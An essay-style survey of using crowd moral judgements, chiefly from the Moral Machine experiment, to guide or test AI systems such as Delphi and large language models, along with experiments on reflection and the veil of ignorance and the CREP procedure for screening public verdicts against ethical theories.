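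The reply would be stronger if Delphi's output described opinion, as in "About 70 per cent of American annotators would call this rude". Delphi instead outputs "it's rude", which endorses that opinion. Jiang and colleagues also mention projects by other researchers that use Delphi's judgements to guide game-playing agents towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue. In those systems, the prediction decides what a machine does, so the further argument is needed. Delphi's developers can fairly answer that language models without such training also produce verdicts, and that nobody chose the opinions those verdicts reflect.

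### Moral Machine dilemmas as a test

Crowd verdicts can also serve as the standard for testing a model that somebody else has trained. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, adapted the car dilemmas for this purpose in four steps:

1. Software generates up to 50,000 random dilemmas and describes each in words, including who dies, who survives and whether the pedestrians are crossing on red.
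2. The model has to say whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" is better.
3. Answers that do not clearly choose a case are discarded.
4. The remaining answers give nine AMCEs, which measure how much each feature sways the choice, as for human players.

The distance between the model and the players is then:

D = √[Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²]

Here mᵢ is the model's AMCE for feature *i*, and hᵢ is the players' worldwide AMCE for the same feature. If a model matches the players on eight features but has 0.2 for age instead of their 0.5, its distance is 0.3.

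The third step repeats a weakness of the original game, in which players could not ask for equal treatment. About 5 per cent of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were invalid, as were about 20 per cent from a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Takemoto excluded a larger version of Llama 2 because it gave almost no valid answers. A model that declines to rank human lives is therefore left out of the results.

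The early results are now mainly of historical interest. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models and found that most favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. On other features, an update could reverse the answers. An early version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash spared pedestrians over passengers about 15 per cent of the time (an AMCE of −0.7), and a later version did so about 85 per cent of the time (an AMCE of 0.7). Anyone who had approved the model for use in a car after testing the first version would have known little about how the second behaved.

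GPT-4's AMCEs for species and number were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the players. Takemoto had already noticed this pattern in 2023 and described such answers as more uncompromising than people's. But this compares one model with an average over millions of people who disagree. If half the players always spared the young and half ignored age, the average would be 0.5, although no player had a preference of that strength. A model that always spared the young would then be 0.5 away from the average, and so would a model that ignored age, even though each agreed exactly with half the players.

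### Size, wording and language

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. Nearly all dated from 2024 or 2025. Larger models were closer to the players:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer, because 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer were also closer, especially the small ones. Size accounts for only half of the variation in distance (on logarithmic scales), and the sizes used for commercial models are estimates because companies do not publish the real figures.

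Takemoto gave every model the same prompt. He acknowledges that other prompts might change the numbers, but expects larger models to remain closer to human judgements. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives reasons for caution, citing earlier findings that the order of the options, their labels and even minor formatting can change a model's answers, including those to moral dilemmas. People's moral judgements also shift with order and wording, and researchers have not settled whether models are more susceptible. But a person at least brings the same memory and character to both versions of a question, so we have some grounds for asking which answer she stands by.

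The language of the prompt may matter too. In 2024, two teams, led by Karina Vida and Zhijing Jin, posed dilemmas of this kind in several languages, and Takemoto calls such cross-cultural checks essential. A more recent study, *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), covers nine languages and uses indices of how well countries are governed. Its first experiment used 15 short scenarios involving institutions and nine controls. Each appeared in both natural phrasing and direct translation, which helps to separate the effect of a language from that of a clumsy translation. However, GPT-4o adapted these scenarios, so some of the phrasing may reflect that model's style. Only the second experiment, which added scenarios that left the institutional setting ambiguous, produced positive findings.

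If answers do vary by language, a tester has to decide which crowd a model should match. The tester could use the same distance formula to compare a model's answers to a Japanese user with those of Japanese players, who showed a weaker preference for the young, or with the worldwide average, which gives the most weight to the countries with the most visitors.

### Can a dilemma be a benchmark?

LaCroix argues that testing a model against crowd verdicts cannot test its ethics, whichever crowd is chosen. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of how well a model performs a task on it. The label on a photograph in an image-recognition benchmark can be right or wrong, because the photograph either shows a cat or doesn't, but a moral dilemma has no correct answer of this kind. Philosophers learn something conditional from a dilemma: if your intuitions about two cases differ, a certain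 principle may explain why. Foot used the runaway tram to think about abortion, on which her readers were more likely to have fixed opinions. LaCroix grants that if we had established that utilitarianism was correct, we could use dilemmas to test whether a machine followed it, but nobody has established this.

The argument is strongest for choices such as a child against a pensioner. It is weaker for some of the Moral Machine's other questions, which are hardly dilemmas. When one group is a copy of the other with extra people added, and nothing else differs, sparing the larger group is right under almost every moral theory. We don't need a survey to call it a mistake when a model usually spares the smaller one. PaLM 2, an older Google model, had an AMCE of −0.3 for number, so it spared the larger group only about 35 per cent of the time.

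The tests can also reveal faults without a set of correct answers. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain its choices, it often responded that fewer people would die, even when the groups were equal or when it had sacrificed the larger one. This is a factual error, whatever one's ethical views. A tester can also swap the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" and see whether the verdict changes. Without this check, a model that always picked the first case would seem to ignore age and gender, provided the software had placed the groups at random. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests for transitivity. If a model rates lying as worse than stealing and stealing as worse than breaking a promise, it should rate lying as worse than breaking a promise.

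To detect discrimination, a tester can change only the victim's gender and count how often the answer changes, but she also needs a reason to object to those changes. A principle can provide one, as the German commission's ban on distinctions by personal features does. Under that ban, the AMCE for gender should be zero, whatever the players preferred. GPT-4's AMCE of 0.4 was therefore a serious fault by this standard, since it meant sparing women about 70 per cent of the time.

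LaCroix's objection doesn't apply to these uses, because they keep the dilemmas but don't judge success by the crowd's answers. They can't show that a model is ethical, since a model that always spared the richer person would pass every test of consistency. Some inconsistency may also be harmless, as when the kidney respondents wavered between two patients they found about equally deserving.

### How closeness becomes a target

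Scoring a model by its distance from the crowd can reward the wrong behaviour. The table shows rounded figures from bin Ahmad and Takemoto for the players, and two invented models that match the players on the other five features. Model A ignores who the victims are, as the German rule requires. Model B matches the players on age, but its preferences for high status, fitness and women are twice as strong as theirs.

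| Feature | Players | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young over old | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High status over low | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fit over large | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Distance from players | 0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Model B scores better than Model A, although it discriminates more than the players do. Most of Model A's distance comes from age. If Model A favoured the young as strongly as the players did, both models would have a distance of 0.37, even though Model A lacks three of the players' prejudices and Model B has the same three at twice the players' strength.

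The distance is harmless as a description of how closely a model agrees with the players, and Takemoto's 2026 paper states that it does not measure agreement with a universal moral standard. But the paper also describes the link between model size and distance as one between size and "moral judgment quality". It suggests that designers could use a model's size to predict how well it will agree with the players, and so weigh computing costs against ethical reliability. A company that aimed to match the players would want its model to favour executives over homeless people, a ranking that most players rejected when they used the sliders. LaCroix adds that companies have a commercial reason to advertise a car as ethical on the basis of a good score on an accepted benchmark.

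In 2023, Takemoto himself criticised models that strongly favoured women, because the German guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights call for equal treatment. The players' milder preference for women conflicts with the same principle, yet a model without that preference scores worse on the distance formula.

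## Experiments that make people reflect before they answer

Most of the crowd verdicts that researchers have fed to algorithms or used as a standard for language models came from people who answered once, without being asked to reconsider. Four of the 20 interviewees in the kidney study changed their minds while thinking aloud. Psychologists can test whether this happens more widely by randomly assigning some people to reflect before they judge a dilemma and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

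Researchers use the word "reflection" for at least four things: giving people more time, having them take another person's viewpoint, giving them more information, and asking them to make their judgements consistent. These address different problems. For example, a respondent who has misread a picture needs to learn what it shows, and more time to think about the wrong facts won't help her.

### More time

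Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, gave people either 5 or 30 seconds to decide whether a driverless car should kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. Of those given 5 seconds, 21.5 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those given 30. The effect could be much larger when the car had two passengers. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian in that case, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian was 4.3 per cent with 5 seconds and 60 per cent with 30, although each of these groups had only about 50 members.

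The first experiment has a flaw in how it excluded participants. The software let people overrun the time limit, so the researchers dropped anyone in the hurried group who took more than about seven seconds and anyone in the other group who took less. This removed 198 of the 807 participants, taking slow thinkers out of one group and fast ones out of the other, so a difference between two kinds of people could look like an effect of time. A later laboratory experiment in Denmark avoided the problem by skipping a dilemma when time ran out and showing it again later. Its 128 participants made 84 decisions each. When they judged as observers, the hurried participants sacrificed pedestrians in 38.8 per cent of decisions and the others in 49.6 per cent, a smaller effect than in the first experiment.

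Frank and colleagues think that hurried people follow a simple rule against harming an innocent pedestrian, while people with more time weigh the lives at stake. Even if this is right, the slower answers are not necessarily better. The hurried answers fit the German ethics commission's rule 9 more closely, because that rule protects people who have no part in creating the risk. Someone who accepts the rule would therefore say that the extra time made the answers worse.

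Giving people time also doesn't make them think, so Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to put them in a reflective mood. Some participants solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers before they judged the dilemmas. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Solving the puzzles first made people's moral judgements more utilitarian. They had presumably learned to distrust the first answer that came to mind, but that improves moral judgements only if first answers to dilemmas also tend to be wrong.

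Someone who agrees to sacrifice one person for five may care a great deal about the outcome, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer doing something to doing nothing. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a more recent study that separated the three. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for acting. This complicates the idea that reflection makes people utilitarian. Asking people to think of reasons may shift their answers in a different direction than only telling them to slow down.

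More time can probably help people correct slips and first impressions. It seems less likely to remove a prejudice, since people can use the time to find arguments for what they already believe.

### Another person's viewpoint

Frank and colleagues also asked participants to imagine that they were the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer. In the first experiment, 22.8 per cent of the "pedestrians" sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 32.4 per cent of the "passengers" and 30.7 per cent of the observers. People favoured themselves only moderately, and about two thirds of the "passengers" still chose to sacrifice themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, a follow-up in four experiments, also points out this limit to self-interest.

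Self-interest seems to matter most when the danger is obvious. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, put 184 people into virtual-reality scenes as passengers, pedestrians or observers. When the car could avoid two pedestrians by hitting a parked van, nearly everyone preferred the van, including the passengers. When it could avoid them only by heading for a cliff, passengers were much less willing to accept this than pedestrians or observers. Viewpoint did not significantly affect whether people would rather endanger a small group with children or a larger group of adults.

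The Moral Machine's players judged as observers. Observers have nothing to gain, which meets one of Rawls's requirements for a judge, but their answers can still favour one side. In Frank and colleagues' online experiments, observers answered much as the passengers did, perhaps because most of the participants often travelled by car. In Kallioinen and colleagues' cliff scene, observers sided with the pedestrians instead. Observers can also lack the certainty that Rawls requires. Among people who chose to endanger the adults rather than the children, observers rated their confidence at 36 out of 100, while people who saw the scene as pedestrians rated theirs at 56 to 59.

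Kallioinen and colleagues ran a second study online with 368 people from 24 countries. Participants largely agreed across viewpoints about what a self-driving car should do, but disagreed more about what human drivers should do. Even so, the researchers warn against basing laws or ethical rules on answers to simplified dilemmas.

### The veil of ignorance

Imagining oneself as the passenger may only replace a pedestrian's bias with a passenger's. The veil of ignorance is supposed to avoid both biases by having people decide as if they didn't know which person they would be. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned the idea into an exercise and tested it in seven experiments with over 6,000 people.

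The exercise comes before the dilemma. In the driverless-car case, a car can save nine pedestrians by swerving into a wall, which kills its passenger. Participants first imagine that they have an equal chance of being any of the ten people, and say what they would want the car to do purely for their own sake:

- If the car swerves, nine of the ten survive, so the participant has a 9/10, or 90 per cent, chance of living.
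- If the car stays on course, only the passenger survives, so the chance is 1/10, or 10 per cent.

In veil-of-ignorance experiments, people first imagine that they have an equal chance of being anyone affected by a dilemma. They then judge the dilemma in its ordinary form, where they have no particular role. People who had done this exercise were more likely to approve of a car that saves nine people rather than one. They were also more likely to approve of pushing one man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and of taking one hospital patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims. The exercise also made people more likely to give a real donation to the more effective of two charities.

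The exercise involves arithmetic as well as impartiality, and either might have changed people's minds. To separate them, Huang and colleagues gave some of the 735 participants in one experiment a version with the odds reversed, so that they had a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. These people did the same sums but were not impartial, and afterwards they were less inclined to save the nine than participants who had reasoned behind the veil. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the groups also had opposite selfish reasons, because the veil group had just noticed that swerving would probably save them and the other group that it would probably kill them. Comparing the groups therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from the veil making people more willing to save the nine and how much came from the reversed odds making them less willing.

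The clearest evidence that the veil can remove a bias comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, describes a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. A participant with a 50 per cent chance of being each patient can expect 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 more years if the older patient gets the ventilator and 0.5 × 55 = 27.5 if the younger one does.

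The first study had 414 participants and a replication had 1,276. The exercise reversed older participants' opposition to giving the ventilator to the younger patient. This can reasonably be called removing a bias, because older people had an obvious interest in their original answer. But the instructions also spelled out the 15 and 55 years, which may have led people to think about the number of years at stake instead of who came first.

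### What equal chances build in

The economist John Harsanyi had used equal chances to argue for utilitarianism long before these experiments. If each of *n* people has a welfare of uᵢ under some rule, a person who is equally likely to be any of them can expect:

expected welfare = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is the group's average welfare. In a group of fixed size, the rule with the highest average also has the highest total, which is what a utilitarian wants. A participant who follows the instructions and calculates correctly will therefore reach the utilitarian answer, whatever she thought before.

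The experiments show that an impartial calculation influences people's later moral judgements, but they can't show that it is the right calculation, because the experimenters chose the equal odds. This weakens the claim in Greene, Huang and Bazerman's *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the findings support consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong.

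Rawls himself did not think that people behind the veil of ignorance, who know nothing about their chances of ending up in any position, should treat those chances as equal. He expected them to choose by maximin, picking the rule whose worst outcome is least bad. He also meant the veil for choosing principles for the basic structure of a society, not for judging car crashes.

Maximin doesn't settle the crash, since somebody dies whatever the car does. It gives a clearer answer if we apply it to each person's chance of survival:

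| Rule | Each pedestrian's chance | Passenger's chance | Chance for someone equally likely to be any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the nine | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Save the passenger | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Harsanyi's reasoning favours saving the nine because that option has the highest figure in the last column. Someone who cares most about the person with the worst chance should toss a coin, since no one's chance then falls below 50 per cent. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, discusses the philosopher John Taurek, who defended tossing a coin even to choose between saving two strangers and saving one, because it treats each of them with respect. Few members of the public seem to agree. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, the overwhelming majority of respondents said they would send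 a lifeboat to five people rather than one.

So the veil may give the right answer about numbers, but the reasoning is a problem. The passenger in the first row is certain to die, and assuming equal odds turns that certainty into a 10 per cent risk run by one imaginary person. Rawls made a similar complaint about utilitarianism, which he thought ignored the distinction between persons. More recently, Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticises a new version of the equal-chance assumption, which the philosopher Lara Buchak uses to defend a modified utilitarianism.

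Martin, Kusev and colleagues, who review experiments of this kind in *Moral Decision Making* (2021), have criticised Huang and colleagues' odds for leaving self-interest in place. A participant who is nine times as likely to be a pedestrian can save the pedestrians for selfish reasons. In a related experiment, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik gave people an even chance of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Their chance of survival was 50 per cent whichever way the car went, so self-interest favoured neither side. They still chose to save the larger group more often than people who imagined being the passenger. But those who imagined being the passenger had a selfish reason to protect the passenger, and removing that reason could by itself explain the difference.

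Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, compared the two philosophers' veils. In their first study, 239 Italians judged a driverless-car dilemma first with no information about their position, then with Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone involved, and finally knowing who they were. They could choose a maximin option as well as the usual two. The veils affected judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned the facts. Participants were also less utilitarian once they knew they were involved.

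Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance doesn't always lead to utilitarian answers. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helps a group, rather than judging individual cases. Those who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off members first. People may feel differently about a principle for sharing a group's gains than about a single crash.

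A veil of ignorance hides a person's own position, so it can remove self-serving bias. It doesn't hide her attitude to risk, and *Cultural theory and political philosophy* argues that the same cognitive biases affect both choices behind the veil and the intuitions people use in reflective equilibrium. The veil also doesn't stop people from ranking others by status. Suppose a car must hit either an executive or a homeless man, and a participant has an equal chance of being either one. Her chance of survival is 50 per cent whichever man the car hits. But if she thinks only of herself, she may prefer to survive as the executive, because she expects a more comfortable life. The exercise would then give her a selfish reason to rank people by status.

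### More information

Correct information can reverse a result. In one of Frank and colleagues' experiments, participants were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on red than one who crossed legally, the opposite of what the researchers expected. When the researchers looked at the picture again, they realised that people might have thought the red light was for the car. In the laboratory, with a clearer picture, crossing on red multiplied the odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. Deliberation could not have corrected the mistake if the picture was misleading.

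But people can know a fact without using it. In another experiment with 302 participants, Frank and colleagues explained that the car drove itself and varied only where the passenger sat. Among participants who imagined being the passenger, 18.4 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front, and 44.9 per cent did so when the passenger sat in the back. Participants seem to have held the person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible, even though the seat had no steering wheel. Asking them, just before they answered, who was controlling the car might have helped them use what they had been told.

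Information about the law is harder to assess. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), the legal scholar Bert Huang found that telling people what the law says shifts their moral judgements of a driverless car's choice. He had earlier found the same for an ordinary trolley case. A person may reasonably take the law into account, since others rely on it. But if a legislature uses the survey to decide what the law should be, some answers will only repeat existing law.

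Knowing the outcome can also matter. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, asked 254 people in one experiment and 269 in another to rate decisions before and after they saw the outcome. Participants preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers rather than AI. Asking them whom the car should hit would not have revealed this preference.

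Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones. Their second experiment described an adult brother and sister who have consensual, harmless sex, which most people condemn. Some participants read a strong argument in the couple's defence: our disgust at incest evolved because of the danger of inbreeding, but this couple used contraception. Others read a weak argument that the act was an expression of love and more love makes the world better. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had extra time to think before they answered.

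This result is more encouraging than a simple shift towards utilitarian answers, because thinking time made people respond to the quality of the argument, which is close to what we mean by reasoning well. But the experimenters decided which argument was strong, and a reader who rejects evolutionary explanations of morality might disagree with them.

### A demand for consistency

Asking people to reconcile their judgements comes closest to reflective equilibrium, but experimenters often try to prevent people from doing this. Kallioinen and colleagues showed each participant the scenes from only one viewpoint, partly because people who remembered their earlier answers might have tried to be consistent with them. That makes sense for measuring the effect of viewpoint, but it means that no participant had to face the conflict between favouring the pedestrian when seeing the scene as a pedestrian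 and favouring the passenger when seeing it as a passenger.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers, who practise looking for such conflicts, are better at it than other people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they varied the order in which professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics judged pairs of moral dilemmas. The order should make no difference, but it influenced the philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

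In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce order and framing effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They used trolley cases and a choice between public health programmes, where saying that 200 of 600 people will be saved sounds better than saying that 400 will die. The delay reduced neither effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they had already held a stable opinion, were no less affected.

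A wish to be consistent may even cause some order effects. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge may judge diverting a trolley more harshly than she otherwise would, because both acts kill one person to save five. If she had started with the trolley, she might have approved of diverting it. Either way, she can find a principle that fits her answers, but the principle will depend on which case she saw first. A survey can cancel this effect in its average results by randomizing the order of the cases. That doesn't help an individual respondent, who needs to see the cases again in a different order to find out whether she still accepts her principle.

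Checking a person's moral verdicts against her own principles can reveal verdicts that conflict with them, but, as with narrow reflective equilibrium, it does not correct a prejudice that is also in her principles.

### When a change is an improvement

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, some philosophers deny that the psychology of moral judgement has any bearing on how we ought to live, because facts about what people think don't entail conclusions about what is right. On this view, no experiment could show that reflection improves a verdict. But an experiment can show that a particular influence affected an answer, and we often know that the influence is irrelevant without knowing the correct answer. Examples include being in the passenger's seat of a driverless car and the order of the questions.

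Researchers can therefore judge an exercise by whether it shrinks the effect of an irrelevant influence. Judging it by whether people become more utilitarian would be circular, for the same reason that Rawls refused to define a competent judge by the answers he gives. Frank and colleagues' laboratory figures show how such a test could work:

| Share of decisions that sacrificed the pedestrians | Hurried | With more time |
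|---|---|---|
| Imagining being a passenger | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| Imagining being a pedestrian | 32.1% | 43.1% |
| Gap | 22.8 points | 14.7 points |

With more time, both groups became more willing to sacrifice pedestrians, which may or may not be an improvement. The gap between them also narrowed by about a third. The online experiments found a similar pattern, with answers differing significantly between viewpoints only among hurried participants. If a rule should not depend on whether the person choosing it imagines herself inside or outside the car, the slower answers are better in this respect, even for someone who dislikes the shift toward sacrificing pedestrians.

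This test would not detect a prejudice that passengers and pedestrians share. If both groups valued executives more than homeless people, there would be no gap between them to shrink, and the exercise could leave the ranking unchanged. To detect the prejudice, an experimenter would have to vary the victims' status and decide beforehand that status ought not to matter.

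## A procedure for screening survey verdicts against ethical principles

Reflection alone may not remove a prejudice that all respondents share. Somebody has to compare their verdicts with moral principles to catch it, and decide what to do when the two conflict. A rule-maker could avoid this work by programming cars to do whatever the public prefers, or by ignoring the public and following moral theory.

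Hardly anyone defends doing whatever the public prefers. In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, the Moral Machine's researchers deny that a policy is wise or just merely because people say they prefer it. John Harris, who dismisses their data as useless, thinks the project depends on that idea anyway. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he reconstructs their argument in four steps. First, researchers find out what the public would prefer. Second, they claim popular acceptance for those preferences and use it to reassure car buyers and manufacturers. Third, they presume that agreement among citizens gives moral licence. Fourth, they treat that licence as permission to program cars that kill people outside to save the people inside.

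Harris thinks every step fails. The step from agreement to moral licence is the easiest to attack, but the researchers disown it. His objection applies better to the voting system that some of them helped build, in which the public's answers decide who is spared when the law doesn't settle the question.

Past prejudices, such as the belief that women should be subordinate to men, give Harris some support, because a survey at the time would have recorded them as public morality. Savulescu and colleagues add that future people may see some of our own intuitions as prejudices too, such as putting humans before animals, which was the strongest preference in the Moral Machine.

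Peter Singer went further, suggesting in a 1974 article that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments" because of where they probably come from. But every moral theory needs starting premises. A utilitarian needs the premise that everyone's happiness counts equally, and people accept that premise, like a verdict about a case, largely because it seems right to them. If philosophers' intuitions may count, Savulescu and colleagues see no reason to exclude the public's unless someone shows that the public's are uniquely untrustworthy.

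A rule-maker who ignored the public would also have to choose an ethical theory. Most theories treat people as equals, but they differ on what this requires. Utilitarians count each person's happiness equally, Kantians respect everyone's dignity, and egalitarians want people to face equal risks. The rule-maker could pick whichever theory supports what she already believes.

Savulescu and colleagues think governments have to set the rule for self-driving cars, even if this means using incentives or compulsion to get people to accept it. Letting owners program their own cars would avoid relying on either a public survey or an ethical theory, but they expect that owners would then protect themselves, their families and people like them, making everyone less safe.

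### From a survey to a policy

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane sketched a middle course in 2019 and set it out fully in 2021. They call it Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, or CREP. It adapts Rawls's method of fitting judgements and principles together, but takes the judgements from the public. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect attitudes. Surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries supply the public's views, and statements by professional bodies and academic research supply the experts'.
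2. Screen them. Deliberators discard answers that come from bias, prejudice or misunderstanding.
3. Compare what remains with several ethical theories, and with professional guidelines and other widely used principles.
4. Revise. Deliberators drop a preference, restrict it to some cases, or ask for more evidence.
5. Form a policy and submit it to the ordinary democratic process.

Screening checks whether the answers depend on the order of the questions, irrelevant details of wording or the respondent's passing mood. It also checks whether respondents understood the case, had time to think and represent the whole population. Deliberators then give more weight to intuitions that experts and the public share, and to what people do over what they say. Savulescu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that researchers could infer the value people place on a life from how much they spend on preventing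 road accidents.

Discarding answers as prejudiced seems to assume the moral conclusions that the procedure is meant to reach. Savulescu and colleagues reply that some screening needs no moral premise. If people change their answer when only the wording changes, they are inconsistent whatever the right answer is. Other screening relies on moral claims that nobody disputes. For example, a verdict that depends only on someone's skin colour can be discarded without consulting ethical theory.

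The comparison with theories can then turn out in four ways:

| Public preference | Ethical theories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Widely held | Most support it | It has a strong claim to shape policy |
| Widely held | All or most reject it | Deliberators dismiss it |
| Not widely held | Most do not support it | Deliberators dismiss it |
| Widely held | Some support it, others reject it | A policy based on it may be legitimate, but has only qualified moral justification |

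Public attitudes matter most in the last row, where the theories divide. When the theories agree, the argument goes, a public that dissents is probably mistaken, because people who start from very different premises have reached the same conclusion. When the theories divide, informed and reasonable people can support either side, so the rule-maker can't claim that one answer is plainly right. She still needs a policy, and public support gives her a reason to choose one over another without relying on the theory she favours.

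Savulescu and colleagues also value policies that several ethical theories support. If a utilitarian and a Kantian accept the same rule for different reasons, they have what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, so the government can justify the rule to more people. Savulescu and colleagues add, more tentatively, that someone who doesn't know which theory is true has reason to prefer a policy that fits most of them.

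### The nine preferences

Savulescu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on the Moral Machine's results. They first concluded that the data were sound enough to use, partly because no preference reversed between demographic groups. They also say that players answered similarly whether they read the written descriptions or used the pictures, although the effects were larger among those who read the descriptions.

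This check is too lenient because it compares two ways of presenting the same forced choice and doesn't test what happens when people have a third option. In Bigman and Gray's surveys, nearly everyone who could choose equal treatment of men and women did so. CREP's own standard is that answers should stay the same when the presentation changes in irrelevant ways. The preference for sparing women fails that standard before any philosopher examines it.

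Savulescu and colleagues compared the preferences with three approaches. They take their Kantian approach from the German ethics commission, which forbids distinctions by personal features. Utilitarians choose whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualists, in a simplified version of Rawls's view, choose from behind the veil of ignorance. Only three of the nine preferences get a full assessment:

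| Players' preference | Savulescu and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | No verdict, though future people may think it a prejudice |
| More people over fewer | Strong claim to shape policy |
| The young over the old | Possibly relevant, perhaps only when the age gap is large |
| Legal over illegal crossing | No verdict, but responsibility for risk needs study |
| High status over low | No verdict, though they mention class discrimination alongside racial discrimination |
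| The fit over the large | No verdict |
| Women over men | Reject |
| Pedestrians over passengers | No verdict, but they doubt that passengers should always bear the cost |
| Staying on course over swerving | No verdict, but it may reflect a bias towards leaving things as they are |

They reject the preference for women because no theory supports it. Men and women can expect roughly equal well-being, so a utilitarian has no reason to distinguish between them, and a contractualist who didn't know which they would be would want an equal chance for each.

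The number of lives at stake is a harder factor to screen, because a strict egalitarian might toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. Utilitarians would save the five. So would contractualists, because behind a veil of ignorance they are more likely to be in the larger group. The public agrees, since only two of 109 respondents chose a coin toss on the lifeboat question in the newborn intensive-care survey, which one of the three authors had helped to run. Savulescu and colleagues therefore set the egalitarian answer aside. However, the German commission's position was less extreme than a coin toss. It objected to swerving into people who were not in danger, and this objection doesn't apply to the lifeboat question, because sending the lifeboat to either group puts nobody new in danger.

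The theories may diverge on pedestrians who cross illegally. A utilitarian considers only the consequences of giving careful pedestrians priority, such as whether more people would obey the lights. A contractualist can also consider what careful and careless pedestrians deserve. The verdicts don't show which of these reasons the players had in mind.

Harris thinks passengers should bear the harm when a self-driving car goes out of control. In a footnote, Savulescu and colleagues answer that the passengers are usually as blameless as the pedestrians. They also share Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's worry that a rule that disfavors passengers would keep people in ordinary cars, which are more dangerous. This second argument would weaken if people used self-driving cars anyway.

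### Age and social status

Age is the best test of the procedure because ethical theories disagree about it and the public's answers vary. The German rule excludes age. Utilitarians usually favour the young, who have more well-being ahead of them. Health economists often reach a similar result with quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the years a treatment adds by a score for how good those years will be.

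Contractualists might be expected to agree with the utilitarians. Suppose you are equally likely to be either of two people in a car's path, and whoever survives will live to 85. The table gives the further years of life you can expect under each rule:

| Ages of the two people | Save the younger | Toss a coin | Save the older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 80 | 37.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 10 and 20 | 37.5 | 35 | 32.5 |

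If the two are 10 and 80, saving the younger gives you 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 expected years, and saving the older gives you 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Tossing a coin would give you 17.5 fewer expected years than saving the child. If they are 10 and 20, it would give you only 2.5 fewer, and you might gladly accept that to give both people an equal chance.

Respondents in the newborn survey gave priority to the infant with the longer life expectancy when the difference was large, but mostly preferred a coin toss when the choice was between 40 years and 41. Savulescu and colleagues infer that a car might save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. The inference is not quite secure, because both patients in the survey were infants. Some people favour the young because an old person has already had a full life, and that reason could not apply to either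 infant.

So two of the three approaches favour the young when the age gap is large, and so did most players. But public support is weaker than it appeared in the game, since the share of respondents who wanted cars to ignore age varied widely with the wording of the question. After proper screening, a rule-maker could say that many people would take a large age difference into account and many would not. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready method for cases where the theories conflict, and they leave the matter to further deliberation and research.

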